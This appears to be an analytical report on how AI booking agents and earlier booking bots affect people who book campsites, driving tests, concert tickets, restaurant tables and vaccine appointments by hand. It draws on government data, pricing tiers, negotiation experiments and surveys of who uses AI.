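Comparing the groups within a single release would not show how much manual bookers lose, because agent users take sites from them. Of the 94.7-point gap at the 100-site campground when p was 5%, 90 points were the agent users' gain and 4.7 were the manual bookers' loss. The researchers would need to vary p to separate the two effects, for example by giving agents to nobody in the experiment on some weekends, a few people on others and many on the rest, with the weekends chosen at random. They would also have to estimate how many campers outside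 the experiment had agents.

A booking should count as a success only if it is for the right date and number of people, and the user wanted and kept it. The researchers should also record fees for unwanted bookings, suspended accounts, and the time each person spent booking or supervising the agent. An agent that gets the booking twice as often but gets one user in ten suspended may not be worth using for someone who books on that platform every week.

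The experiment would need the campground's permission, since some booking sites forbid agents. It would also take real campsites away from people who had not agreed to take part. Researchers could avoid both problems by building a mock booking site and giving vouchers to the people who get a slot. They could then set p exactly and try several agents, but the mock site would need the identity checks and awkward calendars that real agents face.

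## What did earlier booking bots do to people who booked by hand?

Booking bots were taking scarce slots from people who booked by hand long before AI agents existed, and official investigators have examined some of the effects. The closest parallel to today's agents is the booking of British driving tests. Some learner drivers paid a service to find them a single test slot, while resellers used bots to book many slots and sell them on. The government banned both practices in 2026 and has published waiting times from before and after the ban.

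### Why learners turned to bots

The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) runs practical driving tests in England, Scotland and Wales. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, examined delays in getting a test in its *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025). In February 2020 the average wait was just over five weeks. By September 2025 it was 22 weeks, and 70% of permanent test centres had reached 24 weeks, the furthest ahead that anyone could book. Only 5% of slots in those 24 weeks were still free.

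Bots did not cause the original shortage. DVSA estimates that the pandemic prevented 1.1 million tests. The number of people passing the theory test, which learners must take first, then rose by 43% in five years, and DVSA struggled to hire and keep examiners. The weekday fee had stayed at £62 since 2009, although a test now costs DVSA about £86. Many learners would have paid far more than £62 for an early date, so resellers could profit.

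DVSA also hands out slots in ways that favor software. It opens a new week of tests at 6 a.m. every Monday, 24 weeks ahead, and earlier slots appear whenever someone cancels or moves a test. According to DVSA's *Driving test appointments*, most centers have no waiting list, and the agency cannot notify learners when an earlier slot opens, so anyone who wants one has to keep checking.

Cancellation finders charged learners a fee to check for open slots. A learner told the service where and when she wanted a test, and its bot watched the booking site. When a slot appeared, some services alerted her so she could book it herself. Others asked her to confirm, then tried to change the booking for her. A user might now give much the same job to Muse or Dots.

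Resellers took driving test slots before they had customers for them. They booked with learners' licence numbers, sometimes without the learners' knowledge, and the booking site did not check who was using a number. A customer first had to book any test she could get, perhaps hundreds of miles away. The reseller then swapped it for the one she wanted. DVSA had allowed swaps so that driving instructors could put forward whichever pupil was most ready.

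Swaps rose from 39,000 in 2019 to 327,000 in 2024, equal to 17% of all tests that year. Instructors still made ordinary swaps for their pupils, so not all of these swaps were resales. But some learners had more than 100 swaps in their names, more than any instructor would need.

Some buyers paid up to £500 in total, so the reseller could keep as much as £438 on a test that DVSA provided at a loss of £24. When DVSA asked the public about booking, 31% of the 21,656 people who answered the question said they had used a reseller. The share among all learners was probably lower, because people who had struggled to get a test had more reason to respond. Bots can also distort consultations. In a later one on the booking rules, DVSA removed 8,803 responses that it identified as automated, 8.6% of the total, according to its *Improving car driving test booking rules*.

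### What manual bookers lost

Unlike a camper who misses a holiday weekend, a learner who misses a driving test slot can usually get a later one, so learners who booked by hand mostly lost time. The delay could still be expensive. In one DVSA survey, 31% of learners said they needed a licence for a current or future job. Many also had to pay for extra lessons to stay ready.

DVSA's *Giving you a clearer picture of driving test waiting times* (2026) shows that many people waited far less time than the main measure suggests. That measure is the number of weeks until at least 10% of slots are still free, which is the choice facing someone who books today. It was 21.8 weeks in May 2026. The median time people actually waited, which DVSA now also publishes, was 9.7 weeks. Learners who checked regularly, or had a bot check for them, could pick up cancellations long before the dates that were easy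 to book.

Checking for earlier slots helped learners much more at some test centres than at others. At Bradford Thornbury, slots were plentiful only after 15.5 weeks, but the median wait among people tested was 4.9 weeks. At Pinner in London, slots were plentiful only after 24 weeks and the median wait was 23, so even persistent learners rarely got an early test.

DVSA could not tell which bookings bots had made, so nobody can say how much of the delay they caused. Their effect on the booking site is clearer. The National Audit Office reports that daily requests to the site rose from about 10 million in September 2024 to about 50 million a year later, and reached 94 million on the busiest day. The site is almost 18 years old and became unstable at peak times, so people booking by hand had trouble using it.

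Learners also made things worse for one another. Some booked before their first lesson, expecting to be ready by the test date. Others booked at any center with a free slot and hoped to change the booking later. People with tests at Inverness lived an average of 133 kilometers away, compared with 13 kilometers at West Wickham in London. Some were probably students living near Inverness, but many of these bookings kept a slot from a local learner until the holder found a better one.

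DVSA tried for years to stop the bots. It suspended 4,500 business accounts in 2022 and closed another 880 in the first nine months of 2025. It also bought anti-bot software, which worked at first, but bot developers overcame one key defense within a day. In 2025 it tightened the terms for businesses that booked on learners' behalf and limited swaps, first to 30 and then to 10. But businesses could still book and swap tests for learners until May 2026, about five years after testing resumed.

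### What happened after the ban

DVSA's *Changes to driving test booking rules in 2026* gives the new rules and their dates. Since 31 March, learners have been able to change a booking only twice, down from six times. Since 12 May, only the learner may book or manage a test, and nobody may use a cancellation finder. Since 9 June, learners have been able to move a test only to one of the three nearest centers or back to the one they first booked. DVSA can cancel the booking of anyone who breaks the terms, or make them use the telephone instead of the website.

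DVSA published the first results in August, in DVSA's *Listening, learning, changing* (2026). The May figures below come from its earlier release.

| | March 2026 | May 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slots still free to book | 7.7% | 9.3% | 11.8% |
| Weeks until at least 10% of slots are free | 22.1 | 21.8 | 20.7 |
| Median wait of people tested that month, in weeks | 9.0 | 9.7 | 11.1 |

More slots were free, yet the median wait grew by two weeks. DVSA had expected the longer wait because the ban closed the unofficial ways of finding earlier tests.

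The median wait can rise without leaving learners worse off overall. Suppose three of five learners use finders and wait 5 weeks each, while the two who book by hand wait 20. The average is 11 weeks and the median is 5. If all five wait 11 weeks after a ban, the median more than doubles but the average stays the same, because the two manual bookers each wait nine weeks less and the finders' three former customers each wait six weeks longer.

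This explanation works only if more than half of the people tested had been getting early slots. If two finder users waited 5 weeks and three manual bookers waited 15, the average would again be 11, but a ban that equalized everyone's wait would lower the median from 15 to 11. The large gap between DVSA's two measures suggests that most people tested were getting early slots, though many may have found them by hand.

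The limit of two changes could also have lengthened the median wait, and it affects manual bookers too. A learner who used to move her test a few weeks earlier up to six times can now do so only twice, so she may keep a mediocre date while she waits for a much better one.

The increase in free slots also has more than one possible cause. DVSA had 157 more full-time-equivalent examiners in July than a year earlier, and examiners worked overtime. They carried out 197,295 tests that month, a record and 15% more than in July 2025. The number of tests had been growing before the ban, by 8.6% in the year to March, according to DVSA's *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services* (2026). *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks* (Jervis, 2026) reported that the wait on the older measure had fallen below 20 weeks by October. The median wait for people tested in October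 was 10.3 weeks, lower than in July but still higher than in March.

July was also early to judge the ban, because about half of the people tested that month had booked before it began or in its first few days. Tracking the longest waits would be a better measure. If the share of learners waiting more than 20 weeks fell while the median wait rose, that would be good evidence that early tests had moved from finders' customers to manual bookers. Researchers would still need to compare centers with similar growth in examiner numbers.

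Booking an earlier test by hand is awkward under the ban. DVSA tells learners to keep checking, but its site temporarily blocks those who search too often. The advantage may now go to people who can check their phones throughout the day, such as students, rather than those who paid for a finder. A new booking system should eventually let learners state when and where they want a test and then offer them matching slots. DVSA was preparing a trial in July, according to its *New driving test booking service* (2026), but the National Audit Office reports that the agency does not expect to finish replacing the old system until 2030.

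### Concert tickets

Ticket brokers used bots on a far larger scale. In January 2016 the New York attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, published *Obstructed View*, an investigation of concert and sports ticket sales. In one case, a bot bought 1,012 tickets to a U2 concert at Madison Square Garden in less than a minute, enough for 253 ordinary buyers to get four each. Brokers resold tickets at an average of 49% above face value.

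Fans often missed out because tickets had been set aside or sold before the bots started. On average, venues, promoters and artists kept 54% of tickets off general sale, either holding them for insiders or selling them early to groups such as holders of a particular credit card. Suppose a show has 1,000 tickets. If 540 go to insiders and presales and bots take another 200, 260 remain for the general public. Stopping every bot would raise that to 460, which is still less than half.

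Congress passed a law against ticket bots in December 2016, but the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, did not bring its first cases under it until 2021. Limits on tickets per customer do little to stop brokers who can use many accounts. In a 2025 complaint against Live Nation and its subsidiary Ticketmaster, the commission alleged that five brokers controlled 6,345 Ticketmaster accounts and held 246,407 tickets, or about 39 per account.

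Nearly ten years after Schneiderman's investigation, officials were still pursuing much the same conduct. The complaint suggests why the problem lasted so long. Ticketmaster collects fees when it first sells a ticket and again when a broker resells it on its site, and the commission alleged that the company knowingly let brokers exceed its ticket limits. If so, some of the gain from bots went to the company that fans expected to stop them.

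### Restaurant tables

Restaurant reservations were even easier to resell because most cost nothing to book. A ticket broker who misjudges demand is left with tickets he has paid for, but someone reselling a restaurant table can cancel shortly before dinner or not turn up, and the restaurant bears the loss unless it has taken a deposit.

Appointment Trader, a marketplace where people buy and sell reservations, opened in 2021. Adam Iscoe reported in a 2024 New Yorker article, *Why You Can't Get a Restaurant Reservation*, that the site had sold nearly $6 million worth of reservations in a year and that one university student had made about $70,000 reselling tables. The sellers and the marketplace divided the money from these sales, and the restaurants received only what the diners spent on their meals.

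A diner booking by hand might miss a table when it was released, then miss it again because the seller kept it until it was too late for anyone else to use. According to Resy's chief executive, fewer than 2% of the restaurants on Resy were affected. These were presumably the ones where tables were hardest to get.

A New York State ban on selling restaurant reservations without the restaurant's agreement took effect in February 2025, about four years after Appointment Trader opened. The ban is aimed at people who sell tables and does not affect someone who uses software to book her own dinner.

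### One slot for yourself, or fifty to sell

Resale and personal use can reduce a manual booker's chance of getting a site by similar amounts, but they differ in who benefits. At the 100-site campground, a manual booker's chance falls from 10% to 5.3% when 50 of the 1,000 people have personal agents. Campers still get all 100 sites, worth $10,000 to them in total, minus what they pay for the agents.

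If nobody has a personal agent but one reseller's bot takes 50 sites, everyone else has a 5% chance of getting a site by hand. The reseller then sells the 50 sites for $90 each to people who missed out. Those buyers are each $10 better off, and the 50 people who booked by hand are each $100 better off, so campers gain $5,500 in total. The reseller keeps the other $4,500. If the reseller can't sell ten of the sites and returns them to the booking page too late, they stay empty and campers gain $100 less in total.

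One reseller can therefore hurt manual bookers as much as 50 people with agents, which is why a few brokers mattered so much in ticketing. An agent's user normally wants only one campsite, so the harm from personal agents depends on how many people have them. A manual booker can at least buy a site from a reseller, but she can't buy one that an agent has booked for another camper to use.

The resale markups of £438 on a driving test or 49% on a concert ticket are therefore poor guides to how much AI agents will harm people who book by hand. The evidence on cancellation finders is more relevant because each customer wanted only one test. It suggests that automatic checking can get people much earlier dates when a provider has no waiting list, although DVSA's figures do not separate this effect from others.

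AI agents would also strain booking sites, as earlier bots did. DVSA's site is open for 17 hours and 40 minutes a day. An agent that checked it 200 times an hour, as one investor's agent reportedly did on Resy, would make about 3,500 checks a day. About 14,000 such agents would produce 50 million requests, as much traffic as the site received in September 2025. That is one agent for about 2% of the 680,000 people who DVSA estimates have passed the theory test but not yet booked a practical one. If each check required several requests, fewer agents would produce the same traffic.

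Speculative booking could also spread. Learners booked tests in distant towns because they thought they could move them later. A diner can just as easily tell an agent to hold a table while it looks for a better one. DVSA limits speculative booking by allowing one booking per licence number, but a restaurant platform has no equivalent unless it checks identities or charges a deposit.

Measures designed to stop resellers may do little to stop personal agents. Tying a booking to a named person makes it hard to sell, but someone using an agent can book in her own name. DVSA's rule that only the learner may book would not, by itself, reveal an agent working through the learner's own account. DVSA also forbids using unofficial services to scan for appointments, and says anyone helping a learner to book must do so with the learner present. These two rules do not mention AI agents, but an agent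 that checks for cancellations while the learner is away would be hard to reconcile with either.

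## Does a more expensive agent get its user more?

In the campground example, every agent was equally fast. In practice, AI companies sell several versions of an agent at different prices. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether a person has an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. The paper counts speed and reliability as part of quality, and describes a "pay-to-perform" pattern in which premium plans offer better reasoning or faster responses.

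### What the higher plans include

OpenAI publishes many of the limits on ChatGPT's plans. The top plan, Pro, comes in three versions that cost $100, $200 and $500 a month, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Plus, a lower plan, cost $20 a month when it launched in 2023. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* lists the limits on repeated jobs.

| What could help with a scarce booking | Free | Plus | Pro |
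|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant booking through OpenTable, Resy and Yelp | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scheduled tasks running at once | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| How often a task can repeat | Once a day | Hourly | Hourly |
| Tasks that start when an email arrives | No | Yes | Yes |
| Browser agent that can use signed-in websites | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dots (always-on agents) | No | Since December 2026 | Since September 2026 |
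| Fastest version of the GPT-6 Astra model | No | No | $500 plan only |

Someone who wants a restaurant table that is currently available gains little by paying for a subscription. OpenAI has not announced earlier access or better tables for subscribers. Resy presents its ChatGPT connection as a way for restaurants to reach people while they decide where to eat, so it has good reason to want free users too.

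Paying matters more when the restaurant is full. ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers can have a task start whenever a new message arrives in Gmail. One example OpenAI gives is an email announcing that registration has opened. The same feature could respond to a restaurant's alert about a cancelled table while the subscriber is in a meeting.

The task would run in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer jobs, which can't use the restaurant connection, so it would have to use the booking website. Work also asks for confirmation before completing a reservation, even on the most expensive plan. Dots are more flexible because users decide what their dot may do on its own.

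The $500 plan includes Astra Ultrafast, a faster service for the model, which subscribers to the cheaper Pro plans can't unlock by buying extra credits. But a faster model doesn't make a booking site load faster. If a booking takes four steps, each with two seconds of loading and four seconds of processing by the model, doubling the model's speed would cut the total from 24 seconds to 16. That could decide a race between two agents, but a script written in advance would beat both.

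### What more frequent checks are worth

In the earlier example of a cancelled table, 40 people each checked the page once an hour. Suppose another person uses all her scheduled tasks to watch for that table, spacing them as evenly as her plan allows, and each task can read the page.

| Agent | Checks | Chance if it books at once | Chance if approval takes a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free plan | 3 a day | 0.3% | 0.2% |
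| Plus | 5 an hour | 12% | 6% |
| Pro | 15 an hour | 34% | 17% |
| The earlier example's agent | 200 an hour | 91% | 46% |

A free user would do better to check by hand once an hour, which would give her a 2.4% chance. Her free tasks are still useful overnight or for a table few others want. A Pro subscriber has nearly three times a Plus subscriber's chance, but a Plus subscriber who lets the agent book at once does almost as well as a Pro subscriber who takes a minute to approve the booking.

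Scheduled tasks are a clumsy way to watch a page. A dot may check far more often, but OpenAI has not published how often. Jackson thought that checking hundreds of times an hour would probably require a premium AI subscription. The booking platform may limit useful checking more tightly than the AI company does. A more expensive plan would not have protected the investor whose account Resy suspended.

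### How long booking features stay behind a paywall

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser, only to American subscribers to its $200 Pro plan. Restaurant booking was one of its first uses, and OpenTable's *Filling seats with smarter tech* gives the example of asking for a table for two at a named restaurant that evening. Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, reached the Plus plan six months later. Pro users got 400 messages a month and other paying users got 40, according to iphonewalle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Can Complete Tasks For You* (2025).

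OpenAI had introduced scheduled tasks for Plus, Pro and Team subscribers the same January (Fortune, 2025). That July, the AI search company Perplexity released Comet, a browser with a built-in agent. In the table, months run from each feature's first release.

| Feature | First release | Cheaper paid plan | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT scheduled tasks | January 2025, paid plans | At launch | August 2026 (19 months), with tighter limits |
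| OpenAI's browser agent | January 2025, Pro | July 2025 (6 months) | Not by the end of October 2026 (21 months) |
| Perplexity's Comet | July 2025, Max ($200 a month) | – | October 2025 (3 months) |
| Google's restaurant search in AI Mode | August 2025, AI Ultra ($250 a month) | – | November 2025 (3 months), United States |
| Restaurant booking in ChatGPT | August 2026, all plans | At launch | At launch |
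| Meta's Muse | September 2026, free tier | – | At launch |
| OpenAI's dots | September 2026, Pro | December 2026 (2 months) | Not by early December 2026 |

AI companies now extend ordinary restaurant booking to free users quickly, partly because they compete for those users. Features that cost more to run, such as an agent that works all day in its own browser, have stayed limited to paying users for longer, and these features help most with scarce slots.

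Paying for early access to an agent is poor value for most people who want one only for bookings. A diner who paid $200 a month for the three months before Comet became free would have spent $600 for three attempts at a restaurant that releases its tables monthly. She would have competed with few other agent users, but early agents were slow and unreliable.

### When premium agents compete with ordinary ones

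Suppose 1,000 people want the campground's 100 sites. Of these, 60 have premium agents, 200 have ordinary agents and 740 book by hand. Every premium agent is faster than every ordinary one, and every ordinary agent is faster than anyone booking by hand.

| Group | People | Chance with two speeds | Chance if all agents were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium agent users | 60 | 100% | 38% |
| Ordinary agent users | 200 | 20% | 38% |
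| Manual bookers | 740 | 0% | 0% |

Premium users get 60 sites. If all 260 agents were equally fast, premium users would get about 23. The other 37 would all have gone to people with ordinary agents, because manual bookers already had no chance.

A premium agent is worth no more than an ordinary one as long as there are enough slots for everyone with an agent. If 20 people had premium agents and 30 had ordinary ones, all 50 would get a site. The premium agent starts to matter when agent users outnumber the slots.

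With 60 premium agents already in the race, a user who upgrades from an ordinary agent raises her chance of getting a site from 20% to 100%. If a site is worth $100 to her, the upgrade is worth $80 per race. Even if Ultrafast guaranteed that she beat every ordinary agent, moving from OpenAI's $200 plan to its $500 plan would pay for itself only if she faced at least four such races a month, and few people do. Most subscribers to the top plan probably bought it for programming or other work, so any advantage in booking a campsite costs them nothing extra.

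The advantage also shrinks as others upgrade. Suppose everyone has a free agent and the company starts selling a faster one for $20 per release. As in the earlier example of a $20 agent, half the users buy it and together spend as much as the sites are worth, while those with free agents get nothing. So giving everyone a free agent doesn't end the race if some people can buy a faster one.

Sharp and colleagues suggest that falling costs could make "good enough" agents widely available, even while the best ones remain better. A good enough agent would help someone fill out a passport form, because another person's better agent doesn't reduce the supply of passports. In a race for campsites, though, whether an agent is good enough depends on the agents it competes against.

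The comparison also depends on what wealthy people had before. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that agents could give ordinary users the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from personal assistants, lawyers and brokers. Suppose 1,000 campers want 100 sites, and 60 of them used to have assistants who always got them one. The other 940 shared the remaining 40 sites, a chance of 4.3% each. If everyone then got an equally fast free agent, that chance would rise to 10%. Selling a premium agent would bring back much of the advantage that assistants gave, though at a price more people could afford.

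### Experiments with unequal agents

Researchers have tested better and worse agents against each other mainly in bargaining. These experiments measure how well an agent negotiates a price, which is different from how quickly it books a slot.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let agents built on its Claude models buy and sell real belongings for them in an office marketplace in December 2025. Each person had $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted. The agents then negotiated without further input.

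Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone had Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus runs led to actual exchanges.

In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Across all four runs, Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item on average, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so these differences were substantial. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

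The employees mostly didn't notice the difference. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. They also rated deals by the two models as equally fair. A diner with a slow agent would find it even harder to tell, because she would see only that the table was taken.

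A better model may help buyers less than it helps sellers. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller, with five budgets. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost.

Against a strong seller, weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer did. On a $200 hotel room, the stronger buyer would save its user about $2 to $4. Weak sellers facing a strong buyer earned 9.5% less on average, and the worst earned 14% less. Changing the buyer's model altered the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model altered it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

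Some weak models made more serious mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget in 11.8% of cases. But GPT-4o-mini, also a small model, did so in only 0.4%, the lowest rate of the nine models. All nine are now old, so the gaps between the plans on sale today may be larger or smaller.

A more capable model can get its user less. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated purchases in a supply chain and found that a buyer using GPT-4o-mini had an expected profit of $2,782, compared with $2,059 for one using the much newer GPT-5.2. The older model earned more even counting its failed negotiations and irrational deals. GPT-5.2 tended to split the gains more evenly, which helps the seller at the buyer's expense.

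The user's instructions can matter too. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents negotiating over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair had $4,000 to divide. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked, and they earned more if their agents did well.

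Outcomes varied at least as much with agents as when people negotiated for themselves. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, and better models made "not much of a difference." *Agentic Interactions* (2026) calls skill at instructing an agent "machine fluency" and suggests it could become a new source of inequality.

In Project Deal, by contrast, the model mattered, and telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. The two results are compatible because Anthropic tested one difference in style among people who had each spent less than ten minutes on an interview, while the Camry participants wrote whole strategies and could revise them.

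A user's instructions to her agent could matter a great deal in booking. In the three-group example, a user with an ordinary agent has a 20% chance of getting a site on one particular weekend. If she tells her agent that any of four equally popular weekends will do, her chance of getting at least one rises to 59%, as long as the four races are independent. She pays nothing extra for this, but she has to be flexible about dates.

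A small disadvantage in speed can matter much more than a small disadvantage in bargaining. A buyer with a slightly worse negotiator still gets the car at a slightly higher price, but a camper whose agent is half a second too slow gets no site. Stronger models may negotiate better but book more slowly, because they often spend longer reasoning before they act. For a timed release, a small, fast model could be the better choice.

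### When the restaurant sells priority itself

People could pay for better access to restaurants long before AI agents appeared. American Express owns Resy, which keeps some tables for Platinum cardholders and moves these customers to the front of waiting lists, according to The Week's *It's not your imagination — restaurant reservations are becoming harder to get*. The card cost $695 a year at the time, and American Express raised the fee to $895 in September 2025. OpenTable arranged with Uber to give paying Uber One members priority for the most sought-after tables, PYMNTS's *OpenTable Debuts AI-Powered Concierge for Diners* reported.

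Dorsia, a membership service for fashionable restaurants, charges diners between $200 and $25,000 a year. Valinsky reports in *The restaurant reservation wars show no signs of slowing down* that Dorsia has 30,000 paying members, who must also prepay a minimum amount with each booking.

A diner without the card or membership can't book a table set aside for someone else, just as they can't book one an agent has already taken. But a restaurant that agrees to priority access can limit how many tables it sets aside. Suppose 1,000 people want 100 tables, 50 of them have the card, and the restaurant reserves 20 tables for cardholders. The remaining 80 tables go to the other 980 people, including the 30 cardholders who missed out, so each has an 8.2% chance. If those 50 people had fast agents instead, they would all get tables and everyone else would have a 5.3% chance.

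Who receives the money also matters. When diners pay for faster agents, the AI company gets the fee and the restaurant earns the same from dinner as before. A faster agent may fill a late cancellation, but it doesn't create more tables. Dorsia's prepayments secure income for the restaurant and discourage people from booking tables they won't use. The restaurant could spend that income on opening another evening, which would create more tables.

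The American Express arrangement falls somewhere in between. Cardholders pay American Express an annual fee. Restaurants pay Resy a monthly fee to use its platform, and they benefit if cardholders spend more. Mona Panjwani, who opened One40 Rooftop in Manhattan, told Valinsky that she chose Resy partly because its connection with American Express attracts the wealthier customers she wants. She also liked Resy's prices.

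She did consent, but new restaurants need the exposure platforms provide and may accept terms an established restaurant could refuse. The platforms also spend some of the money competing with each other. American Express agreed to pay $400 million for the booking service Tock, and the delivery company DoorDash paid $1.2 billion for another, SevenRooms.

A fast agent still helps when diners can pay for priority. If the 20 reserved tables open to all 50 cardholders at once and nobody has an agent, each cardholder has a 40% chance of getting one. If only one cardholder has an agent, that person is certain to get a table, and the other 49 compete for the remaining 19.

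## Who is left booking by hand?

Most people competing for a scarce slot have no agent, free or paid. No survey shows exactly who they are, but several show that older, poorer and less educated people use AI chatbots much less.

### AI use by age, income and education

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. Its main report, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 49% had ever used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, including 41% of people with lower incomes and 66% of those with upper incomes. Use differed more by age than by income (Pew Research Center, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, 2026).

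| Age | Had ever used a chatbot, 2024 | Ever use one, 2026 | Use one daily, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | 31% |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | 34% |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | 19% |
| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | 7% |

Education matters about as much as age. In June 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI*, 75% of adults with a bachelor's degree said yes, compared with 30% of those who hadn't finished high school. The share rose from 40% in households with incomes under $25,000 to 77% in those with $150,000 or more.

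People with more education usually earn more, so these gaps overlap. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?* (Ford and Ford, 2026) used 7,209 answers from the same survey to separate them, and found that education, income and age each still made a difference. Among households that already used AI, however, income had little effect on how many kinds of task they used it for. If agents follow the same pattern, poorer households that get one may use it about as widely as richer households.

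Britain has a similar age gap. Ofcom, the communications regulator, surveyed 7,533 people in autumn 2025. Its *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports that 54% of British adults use AI tools, including 79% of those aged 16 to 24.

Estimates of overall AI use vary widely between surveys. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) found that 65% of American adults had used an AI platform in the past week, while 49% told Pew three months earlier that they ever used a chatbot. But older people use AI less in all three surveys that give figures by age.

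### Who would let an agent book?

Using a chatbot is very different from letting an agent act. About half of American adults use chatbots, but Muse had reached only about 1.5% of them some weeks after its launch. The Census question closest to delegation was whether anyone had used AI for a task they would otherwise have hired someone to do, and Ford and Ford put that share at 4.6%.

Surveys about agents mostly measure people's willingness to use them. Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 American consumers and found that no more than 11% were willing to let AI make purchase decisions, even for cheap things like household supplies. In a YouGov survey, 56% of Americans would not let an AI shop for them at all, and another 24% would insist on approving every transaction.

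Age seems to affect people's willingness to use AI agents less than it affects their actual use of AI. eMarketer's *AI agents gain traction in ecommerce, driven by Gen Zers and millennials* reports that 47% of Generation Z and 33% of baby boomers were at least somewhat likely to let an agent buy things for them. L.E.K. Consulting's *Thanks to AI, Consumers Are Arriving at Brand and Retailer Sites* (2026) reports that 40% of Generation Z and 13% of baby boomers had used AI to research or compare purchases. Many older people who are open to using an agent may therefore never set one up.

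None of these surveys asked about booking a scarce table or campsite. To illustrate how an age gap could affect who gets one, suppose that 700 people under 50 and 300 people aged 65 or over want the campground's 100 sites. Without agents, the older campers would expect to get 30. Now suppose that 10% of the younger group and 2% of the older group have agents, which is close to the ratio for daily chatbot use. The 76 agent users each get a site, and the other 924 people compete for the remaining 24. Older campers now get about 14 sites instead of 30, and six of those go to the six who have agents.

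The loss could be larger in practice, because retired people would also lose the edge that their free mornings gave them.

### What stops people from using an agent

Some people have no device or connection to run an agent on. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Vaccine signups cater to the tech savvy leaving out many* (2021) describes Allan Potter and his wife, both 73, who had a landline but no computer or smartphone when vaccine appointments went online in Wisconsin. Axios' *Tech troubles snarl seniors' attempts to sign up for vaccines* (2021) reported that 42% of Americans over 65 then had no broadband at home. Some of them had smartphones, and the share is probably lower now.

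Others are online but lack the account a booking requires. In one poor neighborhood in Sweden, residents could book COVID-19 tests and vaccinations only with BankID, a digital identity that many older and disabled people did not have. *Bridging the digital divide* describes disabled older people who relied on trustees to book for them, some of whom were ill or out of reach. An AI agent would not have solved this, because it would have needed the user's digital identity to sign in. A deposit can be a similar obstacle for people without a card. Restaurant booking in ChatGPT is easier for them because it takes no payment.

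Many people don't want to use AI. In *Why don't people use chatbots?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked people who never used chatbots why. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, concern about personal information for 54%, and doubts about accuracy for 45%. Only 29% gave not knowing how to use a chatbot as a major reason, so lessons alone would not persuade most of them to start.

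People have to trust an agent more than a chatbot, because it may hold their passwords and act on its own. In a December 2025 survey, YouGov found that 68% of respondents wouldn't let AI act without specific approval. That caution is reasonable, given the mistakes that some Instinct users have described, but an agent that waits for approval loses much of its advantage in a race for a booking.

Disability can make booking by hand harder, so disabled people have more to gain from an agent. *Disparities in COVID-19 Vaccination Status, Intent, and Perceived Access for Noninstitutionalized Adults* reports on a national survey from mid-2021. Among unvaccinated adults, those with a disability were about twice as likely as others of the same age to report difficulty getting an appointment online. They were also more than three times as likely to report difficulty getting to a vaccination site, which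 a booking agent can't fix.

Agents bring their own risks for some of these users. According to a summary by the law firm Cripps, Britain's competition authority counts people with low digital literacy or cognitive impairments among those vulnerable when agents go wrong. Someone who struggles to read a booking page is also less likely to notice that an agent has booked a table for five instead of two.

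Finally, people may not know that they are competing with agents. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked adults for the first kind of AI that came to mind, fewer than 0.5% named agents. This is weak evidence, because each person gave only one answer and may have known of other kinds. But Gottfried and colleagues report that 30% of people aged 65 and over had heard nothing even about chatbots. A person who blames bad luck for a year of missed campsites has no reason to ask a relative for help or complain to the campground.

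### The race for vaccine appointments

The closest precedent for older people competing with automation is the search for COVID-19 vaccine appointments in the United States in early 2021. Vaccinating health care workers had gone fairly smoothly because it happened at work, but older people had to compete with one another for limited appointments, mostly online. Jeremy Novich, a clinical psychologist in New York, started a group to help people use the booking sites. He told KFF Health News, in *Cruel digital race for vaccines leaves many seniors behind*, that distribution shouldn't be "a race between elderly people typing and younger people typing."

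Volunteers also built tools that anyone could use. In New York, a team ran NYC Vaccine List, and the software engineer Huge Ma made TurboVax, a bot that posted open appointments on Twitter. NY City Lens reported that most eligible New Yorkers could get an appointment only if friends or family helped them check the many providers' websites. One such helper, a 36-year-old teacher, found a slot for her father.

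TurboVax left the booking to people, so those who saw each post had to compete for the appointments. Jeffrey Klausner, a professor of preventive medicine, pointed out to Fortune (2021) that people with hourly jobs can't watch their phones every minute. An AI booking agent could have helped them more than an alert did, by booking an appointment while they worked.

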